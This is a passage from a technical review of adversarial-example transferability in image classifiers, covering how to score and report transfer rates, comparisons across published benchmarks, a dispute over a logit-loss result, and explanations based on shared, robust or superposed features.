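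Separate intervals are too cautious for comparing two attacks on the same images. Suppose a second attack fools the victim on 301 of the 700 images, or 43.0%. Its interval overlaps widely with that of the first attack. But the two attacks may mostly succeed on the same images. If 31 images fool the victim only under the second attack and 10 only under the first, the difference is 21/700, or 3.0 points, with a standard error of

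√(31 + 10 − 21²/700)/700 ≈ 0.9 points.

The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the second attack is very probably better on images of this kind.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of images. Inkawhich and colleagues averaged their 1,000-class results over four random sets of 10,000 images and found standard deviations below one percentage point, which is good evidence that another set of ImageNet images would give similar rates. But they used the same trained networks for all four sets, so the small deviations don't show how much the rates would change with a newly trained surrogate or victim.

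### What a paper needs to state

For other researchers to compare a transfer rate with their own, a paper needs to give at least:

- the number of images, how the experimenter chose them, and which models had to label the originals correctly
- each victim's error rate on the originals, if the test includes images that it mislabelled
- whether the denominator leaves out examples that failed on the surrogate, and the white-box success rate in either case
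- whether success means any wrong label, an unrelated label or the target class, and whether the rule is top-1 or top-5
- how the experimenter assigned the target classes
- whether the score uses the last step of the attack or any step that fooled the victim
- the rate for each surrogate and victim, with an interval, before any average
- the size of the perturbation, and the error rate under noise of the same size
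- how each victim resizes and crops its input.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but it can change the measured transfer rate. Li and colleagues tested the same I-FGSM examples, generated on a ResNet-50, with and without the victims' standard resizing and cropping. The average untargeted rate was 12.2% with these steps and 13.8% without them.

Researchers can avoid most arguments about scoring by publishing one row for each image and pair of models, with the true label, the target class, and both models' five highest-scoring labels before and after the attack. Others could then calculate nearly every rate in this section. For the normalised rate, they would also need the results of attacking each victim directly.

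## Benchmarks that re-run published attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack usually also choose the images, models, settings and older attacks to compare it with, so two papers can report different transfer rates for reasons unrelated to their attacks. A benchmark removes most of these differences in setup by running many published attacks on the same images and models at the same perturbation budget. Because it includes both old and new attacks, it also makes it easy to see when a new attack beats only weak baselines.

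A benchmark can't show which attack is best in general, since the ranking may change with the budget, the surrogate model or the scoring rule. Its builders also have to rewrite or adapt other people's code, so a low transfer rate could mean a weak attack or a faulty implementation of a good one.

### Three earlier benchmarks

In 2022, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 attacks against nine defences, using the same 5,000 images on which they measured how visible the perturbations were. Some attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step, a technique that improves almost any attack. When all the attacks that alter the input used the same number of copies, the 2019 input diversity method outperformed every later attack of this type.

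For TA-Bench (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues implemented more than 30 attacks and tested them on 25 models, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They first searched for the best combination of simple techniques, which was momentum, random resizing, shifting, added noise and randomly dropping patches of the perturbation. They then added published methods to both plain I-FGSM and this stronger basic attack. The table gives untargeted transfer rates, in percent, averaged over ten surrogates, for three methods that attack the surrogate's internal features.

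| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the stronger basic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 57.6 |
| NAA | 27.4 | 57.4 |
| ILA++ | 20.2 | 58.5 |
| FIA | 19.9 | 45.9 |

NAA more than triples the transfer rate when added to I-FGSM, but it adds nothing to the stronger attack, and FIA lowers that attack's rate. Simpler changes to the image and the momentum improve transfer more than attacking internal features does, although the I-FGSM results alone would make feature attacks look like a large advance.

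Li and colleagues also examined VT, IR and TAIG, three methods that compute many gradients per step (20 for VT). They gave simple baselines the same number of gradients and the same kinds of altered images, and the baselines transferred better than all three. The gains reported for these methods may therefore come mostly from averaging gradients rather than from the ideas their inventors credited.

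*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 transfer attacks with both untargeted and targeted goals. On ImageNet it used five surrogates and 17 victims, three of them adversarially trained. SIA, which transforms blocks of the image separately, was the best untargeted attack. The best targeted one was the Bayesian attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate and samples many slightly different versions of it. The 2019 input-diversity attack again beat some later methods. Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of attacks, and the best pair, SIA with an ensemble of surrogates, reached an untargeted rate of 78.5%.

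BlackboxBench counts a transfer as successful if the attack changes the victim's label, even from a wrong label to the right one. An image that the victim mislabels in the same way before and after the attack doesn't count, which removes much of the problem with clean errors.

### The benchmark of February 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred attacks and ran most of them with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate model and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used the 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition, which come with preassigned target classes. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

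The eight undefended models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five columns of each results table report results for defences. AT is an adversarially trained network, and RS classifies noisy copies of the image and combines the answers. HGD, NRP and DiffPure are designed to clean the image before it is classified.

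OPS had the highest untargeted average, 91.2%. It also came first in the smaller re-run by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, even at 4/255, so its lead doesn't depend on the large budget. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, came second with 86.4%, but its rank seems to depend more on the budget. BlackboxBench lists DRA among the methods that generally need larger budgets. In TA-Bench, at 8/255, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with DRA gave 48.9% with the stronger basic attack, while an ordinary ResNet-50 gave 64.3%.

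Many newer attacks did worse than older ones. In the table of gradient-based attacks, ten of the 21 attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, a momentum version of VT, have a lower average than its 52.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues see this as a sign that comparisons in the original papers were unfair. Their comparison uses the same number of steps for each attack, but the number of gradients varies. VMI-FGSM computes many gradients per step and AI-FGTM, one of the ten, computes only one, so AI-FGTM's average of 36.3% doesn't show that it is worse for the same amount of computation.

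### The same attacks with and without a target

The next table compares six attacks that the benchmark ran from ResNet-50 in both targeted and untargeted form. The first two columns show each attack's average rates, in percent, over the seven other undefended models.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted, on ResNet-50 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5 | 23.7 | 84.4 |
| L2T | 85.5 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
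| BSR | 84.5 | 27.0 | 100.0 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8 | 25.9 | 100.0 |
| BFA | 80.7 | 3.7 | 24.8 |
| STM | 79.3 | 15.1 | 99.9 |

Five of the attacks have untargeted rates within about six points of each other, but their targeted rates range from 3.7% to 77.6%. An attack's untargeted rate is therefore a poor predictor of its targeted rate. BFA's targeted rate is low mostly because it often failed to reach the target even on the surrogate. BSR, DeCoWA and STM almost always reached the target on the surrogate but still transferred far less often than L2T, which picks a new combination of image transformations at each step.

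The ranking of victim models also differs between untargeted and targeted attacks. All six attacks caused more errors on VGG-16 than on Visformer, but all six produced the target class more often on Visformer. With BSR, for example, the untargeted rate was 96.8% on VGG-16 and 89.3% on Visformer, while the targeted rate was 27.2% on VGG-16 and 55.8% on Visformer. It may be easy to make VGG-16 misclassify an image, which helps an untargeted attacker much more than a targeted one.

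These comparisons pair a short untargeted run with a long targeted one, so they don't isolate the effect of the goal. On Visformer, L2T even has a higher targeted rate (93.6%) than untargeted rate (88.0%). A single batch of examples scored both ways couldn't produce that result, because every targeted success is also an error, so the targeted examples would have an untargeted rate of at least 93.6%. The untargeted attacks might also have done better with more steps.

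L2T's untargeted and targeted rates are nearly equal against the HGD defence (85.5% and 86.8%) but far apart against NRP (80.2% and 2.7%). NRP may remove the pattern that carries the target class but leave the image damaged. It may also cause errors itself, since even I-FGSM, which transfers poorly, has an untargeted rate of 42.3% against it.

### 62.7% or 22.8%?

Zhao, Liu and Larson originally reported a targeted transfer rate of 62.7% for the logit loss from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. In the 2026 benchmark, the rate was 22.8%. Both studies used the same 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Sampling error with 1,000 images is about three percentage points in either direction, which is too small to explain the difference.

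Other papers also support the original figure. *Everywhere Attack* reports 61.9% for the same pair with 200 steps. Li, Wang and colleagues got 51.9% with Admix-DIM, another attack that uses input diversity.

The benchmark's logit attack reached the target on its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, whereas Zhao, Liu and Larson describe a perfect success rate. If the attack had transferred at the original rate of 62.7% whenever it worked on the surrogate, and never otherwise, its transfer rate would have been 0.572 × 62.7%, or about 36%. Failure on the surrogate could therefore explain about 27 percentage points of the 40-point gap, leaving 13 unexplained.

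Results for other victim models and attacks help narrow down the cause. The earlier figures below come from Zhao, Liu and Larson for the first two attacks and from *Everywhere Attack* for CFM. All figures are targeted transfer rates, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Attack | VGG-16, earlier | VGG-16, 2026 | Inception-v3, earlier | Inception-v3, 2026 | ResNet-50 itself, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
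| Logit loss | 62.7 | 22.8 | 9.4 | 19.4 | 57.2 |
| Po+Trip | 34.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 100.0 |
| CFM | 77.2 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 46.9 | 99.1 |

All three attacks did worse on VGG-16 than before and better on Inception-v3. A mistake in the code for the logit loss wouldn't explain the changes in the other two attacks. Stopping the attacks too early should have lowered their success rates on both victim models. After 20 steps, the original logit attack reached 24.0% on VGG-16, close to the benchmark's figure, but only 3.0% on Inception-v3.

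Zhao, Liu and Larson added momentum, translation invariance and input diversity to every attack in their table. Wang, Ge and colleagues say they use momentum alone by default for new loss functions, with exceptions for methods that change the optimisation procedure, and leave the details to their code. Input diversity accounts for most of the original attack's transfer, so omitting it could easily have lowered the rate on VGG-16 by 40 points. But omitting it should also have lowered the rate on Inception-v3 and made the surrogate easier to fool, not harder, so it could be only part of the explanation.

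The torchvision library now offers ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, and Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend them because they are more robust. If the benchmark follows this advice, its ResNet-50 will have different weights from the one in the original tests, which could raise transfer to one victim and lower it to another. Such effects can be large. When Li and colleagues used three transformers with the same architecture but different training as surrogates for one attack, SE, the untargeted transfer rates were 64.1%, 75.3% and 81.4%.

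New weights might also explain the failures on the surrogate, though less directly. Po+Trip and CFM nearly always reached the target on the same network, so the network isn't generally hard to attack. The logit loss raises the target's score without pushing any other score down. On the newer network, another class's score might rise along with the target's and stay higher. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

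Zhao, Liu and Larson's main table lists the victim model only as "VGG16". In another comparison, they used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. If the benchmark used the version without batch normalisation, the two studies may have attacked different networks under the same name.

**Image size.** The original study used images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the benchmark shrinks them to 224 by 224. At the larger size, the attack can change 78% more pixel values under the same budget. Inception-v3 normally takes the larger size, so smaller images could make it easier to fool, which fits the direction of the change. In Li and colleagues' test, resizing and cropping changed the average untargeted rate by less than two points, but their attack was plain I-FGSM, and a targeted perturbation may be more easily disrupted.

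The original used a step size of 2/255, and the benchmark uses 1.6/255. This difference is very unlikely to matter, because Zhao, Liu and Larson found that converged attacks were not sensitive to step size.

The newer weights seem the most likely main cause, perhaps together with the lack of input diversity. Four runs could test this by using the old and new weights, each with and without input diversity. At the original attack's speed of three seconds per image, all four would take less than three and a half hours on one graphics card.

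### Errors and odd averages

The commentary in the 2026 benchmark doesn't always match its tables. Wang, Ge and colleagues say that *Everywhere Attack* has the best targeted performance on nearly all models and defences, but it averages 41.3% while L2T averages 56.6%, and L2T equals or beats it in every column. The statement is true only if it excludes attacks originally designed as untargeted. The tables also don't support the claim that purpose-built targeted attacks generally do better than adapted untargeted ones. The four purpose-built attacks that transform the input average 20.7%, and the five adapted attacks average 31.9%.

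L2T's figures could themselves be wrong, but not because the benchmark counted any wrong label as a success. L2T scored 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. Counting any wrong label would have raised that to about 40% or more, because the model makes many errors even without an attack.

OPS fails this check, with a rate of 45.2% on the same model. Its rates on the other four defences are also high, at 70.0% on HGD, 36.3% on RS, 48.8% on NRP and 39.1% on DiffPure. All five exceed I-FGSM's untargeted rates on the same defences, as they probably would if the benchmark had counted every error as a success. On undefended victim models, OPS's rates look like those of an ordinary targeted attack.

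The most likely explanation is that someone used the untargeted rule to score the OPS examples, but only on the defences. The paper's only formula for the success rate is untargeted, counting any wrong label as a success, so readers can't check this from the text. On the seven undefended victim models alone, OPS drops from third to fifth among the nine input-transformation attacks.

The results don't support another of the paper's conclusions, that attacks on internal features consistently beat attacks on the logits. Wang, Ge and colleagues cite CFM, FFT and Po+Trip as examples of stronger feature attacks. CFM averages 37.7%, compared with 14.8% for the logit attack, but FFT averages 13.3% and Po+Trip 11.6%. Po+Trip also doesn't use internal features, since the paper describes it as a loss computed from the logits.

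The averages also include the surrogate, which inflates the score of any attack that overfits to it. SU averages 10.8%, but 100% of its examples succeeded on the surrogate, ResNet-50, and its average on the other models is 3.4%. The effect is larger for the basic ensemble attack, which averages 26.2% almost entirely because of success rates above 98% on three networks and 40.4% on VGG-16. Those four networks were the surrogates in the untargeted ensemble test, and the attack probably used them here too. Its average on the other nine models is 0.3%.

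### Saved files, weights and computing costs

Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Saving as PNG only rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which changes it by at most half a unit and can't push the perturbation past a budget of 16. JPG also applies lossy compression, which can change the values much more and may take them outside the budget. The choice of format therefore changes the test, so a paper should say which one it used.

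The advice is to load torchvision's "DEFAULT" weights. This gives a more up-to-date victim model, but "DEFAULT" refers to whichever weights the installed release treats as best, and these can change. A result is easier to reproduce if the paper names the exact weights or gives a checksum of the file. Old weights are also still needed to check old results, as the logit attack shows.

Wang, Ge and colleagues ask that future papers report each attack's computational overhead, but their own tables don't include it. A column for the number of gradients computed per image would be useful because that number doesn't depend on the graphics card. A 300-step attack needs 300 gradients per image if it uses one copy of the image at each step, and 6,000 if it uses 20 copies.

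### Stricter tests

The 2026 benchmark keeps a perturbation budget of 16/255. Zheng, Wu and colleagues note that recent attacks and benchmarks have moved to 8/255 and even 4/255, because 16/255 is now relatively easy for strong attacks.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks, some of which also query the victim, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The victims included leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by how well they resist direct attacks. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, had a success rate of 87.39% on an undefended model and 2.17% on an adversarially trained model from 2020. In the 2026 benchmark, LGV scores 44.6% on an adversarially trained model, but that test used four times the budget and counted the victim's existing errors as successes, while *RobustBlack* counted only changes of label.

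They also found that models that resist direct attacks tend to resist transferred ones. But using such robust models as surrogates raised the average success rate across attacks and victim models by 6.49 percentage points.

*TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) examined attacks that use several surrogates and then refine the result with a few queries to the victim. Its 16 scenarios cover two datasets, similar or dissimilar surrogates, and robust or ordinary victims, and every attack gets the same query budget. Existing methods did not generalise well to the harder scenarios, and the queries brought little or no benefit. Earlier papers had attributed much of these attacks' success to the queries, apparently because they tested only in favourable conditions.

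Benchmarks could avoid many disputes about code by publishing the finished perturbations. X-TransferBench, released with *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), does this for universal perturbations, each of which works on many different images. Anyone can add the same perturbation to their own images and test it on a new model without reproducing the surrogate, the loss or the number of steps.

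## What wrong labels show about shared features

Success rates leave out which wrong label each fooled model gives, and that label is useful evidence. If the surrogate and the victim give the same wrong label, they probably respond to the perturbation in similar ways. Suppose a perturbation adds a faint feathery texture to a photograph of a dog. If both models label the image "hen", they may well share some sensitivity to feathers. If the surrogate labels it "hen" and the victim labels it "doormat", the attack has still fooled both, but it may only have obscured the dog's features for the victim.

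For a targeted attack, the targeted transfer rate already measures how often the victim model and the surrogate give the same wrong label. An untargeted attack has no target label, so experimenters compare the victim's prediction with the surrogate's wrong label.

### How often two fooled models agree

Liu and colleagues made untargeted examples on VGG-16 and ran them through all five of their ImageNet models. For each pair of models, the table shows how often both gave the same wrong label, as a percentage of the images both mislabelled.

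| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 28.6 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 29.9 | 40.0 | | |
| VGG-16 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 22.9 | |
| GoogLeNet | 12.8 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 16.8 |

If the two models' errors were independent, their wrong labels would match with probability Σⱼ q₁(j)q₂(j), where q₁(j) and q₂(j) are the shares of each model's errors that go to label j. This probability is about 0.1% for errors spread evenly over 999 labels, and common wrong labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" raise it. Based on the most common wrong labels that Liu and colleagues list, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 would agree by chance on at most about 4% of the images, but they agreed on 22.9%. Two one-step attacks gave similar ranges of agreement, 13% to 35% and 13% to 43%.

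The ResNets matched one another's wrong labels more often than any of them matched VGG-16's, even though the adversarial examples were made using VGG-16's gradients. Untargeted success rates at this perturbation size were almost the same for related and unrelated models, so comparing the wrong labels revealed a similarity that those rates did not show.

The low targeted rates of 2016 were measured on remote target classes that Liu and colleagues chose by hand. The other models gave the target label on only 1 or 2 images in 100. When the attack was untargeted, VGG-16 mislabelled all 100 of its own examples, and each of the other four models repeated its wrong label on 15 to 19 of them. Wrong labels from VGG-16 therefore transferred about ten times as often when the attack could produce any wrong label.

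Some of that agreement may come from the photograph rather than the perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues found that most untargeted errors in their tests went to labels that the victim already ranked near the top. If two models have the same four runner-up labels for a picture of a dog, and damage to the picture pushes each model onto one of the four at random, they will agree 25% of the time without sharing any response to the perturbation. A randomly chosen target class largely avoids this problem, because the models are unlikely to rank it highly for the original photograph. For untargeted attacks, an experimenter could measure how often the two models choose the same wrong label when random noise makes both mislabel an image.

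### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied agreement systematically. They kept only images that both models labelled correctly at first and that fooled the surrogate after the attack. Each victim's answer then falls into one of three groups:

- unfooled: the victim still gives the true label
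- same mistake: it gives the surrogate's wrong label
- different mistake: it gives some other wrong label.

They used three image datasets with ten labels each and ran one-step and ten-step attacks, both untargeted and with random targets. To vary the similarity between models, they trained each architecture three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones. They also used earlier checkpoints of the surrogate as victims.

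When the victim models mislabelled an image, they usually gave it the same wrong label as the surrogate. In one targeted test on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, VGG-16 mislabelled 676 of the 4,586 images that had fooled ResNet-18. It gave 426 of those 676 images (63%) the same wrong label as ResNet-18. If VGG-16's errors had been spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, the share would have been 11%.

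Victim models that were fooled more often also made the same mistake as the source model more often, with a correlation above 0.99. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are strongly connected. However, same mistakes made up most of the errors counted, so the two rates would have tended to rise together anyway. It would be better to correlate similarity with the share of errors that are same mistakes.

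Different mistakes never disappeared, even between two networks that had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in details such as the order of their training images. For such a pair, a one-step targeted attack on the STL-10 dataset produced around 20% different mistakes. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

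The number of labels also affects how often two models make the same mistake. Waseda's group repeated the tests on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, where errors spread evenly across the labels would match about 1% of the time. Of VGG-16's errors on targeted examples from ResNet-18, 6% to 10% were same mistakes, depending on the attack. That is well above chance but far below the 63% on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks produced many more same mistakes. When the one-step attack led to different mistakes, the two wrong labels tended to share a manufacturer, so the victim might predict a different Boeing from the one the surrogate predicted.

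### Training on images with the wrong labels

Agreement suggests that two models respond to the same pattern, but not whether that pattern has anything to do with the class they name. It could be a quirk that both networks happen to have. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by using adversarial examples as training data:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a target class. In one version it was random, and in the other it was always the next label on the list, so that every cat might be assigned "deer".
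3. They ran a 100-step targeted attack on the ResNet-50, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This is an RMSD of at most 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale.
4. They stored each altered image with its target class as its label. To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

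The table gives its accuracy, in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, next label as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The new classifier never saw a picture of a deer labelled "deer", except by chance in the random version, so it must have learned something about deer from the perturbations. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the perturbations contain non-robust features of the target class.

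The version with shifted labels has lower accuracy but gives stronger evidence. With random targets, a perturbation might add a little of the target's visible appearance, and a classifier could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of this leakage. With shifted labels, the visible content is always misleading. The pictures labelled "deer" all show cats, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would call real cats "deer" and score close to zero.

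When the perturbations were made on an adversarially trained network, the new classifier labeled only 5.8% of the ordinary test images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the next label on the list. With perturbations from the ordinary network, it labeled 43.7% correctly and gave 16.2% the next label.

To connect this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted collection, and separately measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same designs. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. Some architectures may be easier to confuse in general, which could explain part of this untargeted result. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only the target class as a success, and found the same pattern, which general fragility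 is much less likely to explain.

The comparison is only a correlation across five architectures. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for reasons that have little to do with the features in the data. The accuracy figures are more reliable. They show that perturbations made on one network can contain patterns useful for recognising real images, but they don't show that every transferred attack works through such patterns.

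### Perturbations that teach nothing

In 2019, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but not another with the same architecture and training data. A classifier trained on these examples did poorly on ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore closer to bugs in a single network than to features of the data.

The result still fits Ilyas's account of transfer fairly well. Perturbations that transfer to other networks can also teach a new classifier about the target class, and Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new classifier about that class. An attack can reach 100% success on the surrogate with either kind of perturbation, so a high white-box success rate is poor evidence of a feature in the data.

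### One image with features of two classes

Cases where two networks make different mistakes are harder to explain by shared features. If a perturbation contains features of "frog", and both networks use such features, it is unclear why one of them should classify the image as "dog".

Waseda and colleagues propose that one perturbation can contain features of several classes, and that networks weight these features differently. They illustrate this with a calculation for a task with two labels and 1,000 weak features, each with a correlation of about 0.11 with the label. Classifier A gives the features steadily increasing weights from the first to the last, and classifier B gives them the same weights in reverse order. Both are more than 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses the first 500 features, A is still right about 93% of the time because it gives those features less weight, while B,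 which uses the same features, is right only about 7% of the time.

Waseda's group looked for this in real networks by making perturbations that each pushed one network towards one random class and a second network towards another. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 this worked for more than 90% of the images, even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. The group then followed Ilyas's procedure twice with the same altered images, labelling them first with one network's target and then with the other's.

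In an experiment on CIFAR-10, each perturbation targeted one class for ResNet-18 and a different class for VGG-16. New classifiers trained on the perturbed images, labeled with ResNet-18's target classes, reached 51% and 54% accuracy on ordinary images. A new VGG-16 trained with VGG-16's target classes as labels reached 71%. The perturbations therefore contained useful features of both target classes at once.

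One result is effectively no better than guessing, although the paper describes every result as better. A new ResNet-18 trained on VGG-16's targets got 10.2%, when guessing gives 10%. The images must have contained usable features, because the new VGG-16 learned from the same data. Either ResNet-18 makes little use of the features that VGG-16 relies on, or that training run failed. The first explanation would support the idea that networks differ in which features they use. A single failed run is less likely because another pair of networks gave a similar result, with 11.0% for ResNet-18 and 73.1% for VGG-16.

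If networks weight features differently, attacking several at once should favour the features they share. Waseda and colleagues added a DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate in the test from ResNet-18 to VGG-16. Out of 5,000 images, same mistakes rose from 426 to 842 and different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But the combined attack also failed much more often on ResNet-18, and among the images that did fool ResNet-18, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. Same mistakes increased by both measures.

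### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept the attack fixed and changed the features available to it. Their surrogates were ResNet-50s adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of different maximum sizes, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. The attack ran for 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a different target class, at a budget of 16/255, and used momentum, translation invariance and input diversity.

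The table gives targeted transfer rates, in percent, for two losses and three training budgets. ResNet-50v2 is a revised version of the surrogate's design. CLIP was trained to match images with written descriptions instead of predicting ImageNet labels.

| Victim | Logit loss, 0 | Logit loss, 0.1 | Logit loss, 1 | Cross-entropy, 0 | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
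| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-50v2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

Spread over a whole 224 by 224 image, a training budget of 0.1 is an RMSD of about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Yet it doubled the rate on VGG-16 with the logit loss and raised the rate on ViT more than eightfold. The surrogate also affects which loss is better. With the ordinary surrogate, the logit loss gives a higher rate than cross-entropy on every victim in the table, but at a training budget of 1, cross-entropy gives the higher rate on all four convolutional networks.

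Springer and colleagues report that untargeted transfer also improved. They measured it by counting any wrong label on the targeted examples, so they didn't test an attack designed to cause errors. Some victims also had less room for improvement, such as DenseNet-121, where the untargeted rate from the ordinary surrogate was already at least 77.9%. Untargeted gains can still be large, since Wang and colleagues' robust Swin-B greatly raised untargeted rates with plain PGD.

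To find out whether the networks share many features or just a few fragile ones, Springer and colleagues dropped the labels altogether. They altered one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated image. They then compared the victim's internal responses to the same two images, using the cosine between them. The averages cover 9,900 pairs of images:

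| Victim | Training budget 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

These cosines are comparable only within a row. Some networks give fairly similar internal responses to any two photographs, so CLIP's 0.529 doesn't mean it shares more with the surrogate than VGG-16 does. Within each row, similarity rises with a little robustness and falls with a lot, much as the targeted rates do.

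Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, while ordinary networks have much less in common with each other. All their ImageNet surrogates were ResNet-50s, so the second half of that conclusion is based on one ordinary surrogate.

Alternatively, the ordinary ResNet-50 may have the shared features, but with gradients too noisy for the attack to find them. Jiang and Chen measured less gradient noise in adversarially trained models. The internal-response test can't settle this, because it relies on gradients from the same surrogate. But noise alone doesn't easily explain the decline at high training budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile patterns that ordinary victims use, so attacks computed on those networks don't alter these patterns. Consistent with this, they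 found that targeted transfer to adversarially trained victims kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

### Are the shared features robust?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed that robust features are more universal, and that attacks which exploit them should transfer better. A feature is robust only relative to a perturbation budget, so these positions do not necessarily conflict.

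For Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues made their perturbations with an L2 budget of 3, which is 30 times the training budget of 0.1 at which Springer's surrogates did best on convolutional victims. The attack run on those surrogates, at 16/255, allows an L2 norm of up to about 24, or about 240 times the training budget. A pattern can withstand a perturbation of 0.1 and still flip at 3 or 24, so it would count as robust in one experiment and non-robust in the other. The results are compatible if the most widely shared features withstand tiny perturbations but can be altered by an ordinary attack.

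Robustness also depends on the network that computes the feature, so calling a feature "robust" because a robust network uses it can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, then trained ordinary classifiers on it. Under a strong attack at 4/255, a classifier trained with labels was only 3.5% accurate.

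### Transfer between training methods

The main argument of that paper is that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Most transfer experiments use networks that learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn without labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal responses to altered copies of the same image
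- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

They extracted non-robust features from an ordinary classifier and trained networks by each method on images containing only those features. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal responses and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labelled training, 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. For features taken from a robust network, the ratios were 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775.

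Transfer depended more on the training method than on the architecture. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when one was trained with labels and the other by contrastive learning.

This narrows Ilyas's account considerably. Non-robust features can't be equally useful to every network that learns from the same images, and the features two networks share seem to depend on the task as well as the data. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that non-robust features are not real features. The CIFAR-10 results are less extreme than that, since the lowest ratio was 0.307 and guessing among ten labels would give little more than 0.1 if accuracy on natural images is high.

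In Springer's tests, adversarial examples made with an ordinary ResNet-50 caused CLIP to predict the target class only 0.4% of the time, as Li and colleagues would expect for networks with different training objectives. With a surrogate trained at a budget of 1, the rate was 26.7%. The most fragile features may therefore be specific to one training method, while somewhat sturdier ones are common to several. However, CLIP is an easier test than a network trained on images alone, because it learned from written descriptions, which often name the object in the picture.

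### Interference between features

A newer explanation is based on what researchers call superposition, where a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so changing one feature also shifts the network's measure of others. This explanation doesn't require the perturbation to contain any pattern typical of the target class.

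Suppose the directions for ten unrelated features each have a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for "feathers". If an attacker raises each of the ten by 0.5, the network's measure of feathers rises by 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5, even though the image contains no feathers. Two networks trained on the same data might arrange their features similarly, for instance by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. The same perturbation would then push both networks towards the same wrong label.

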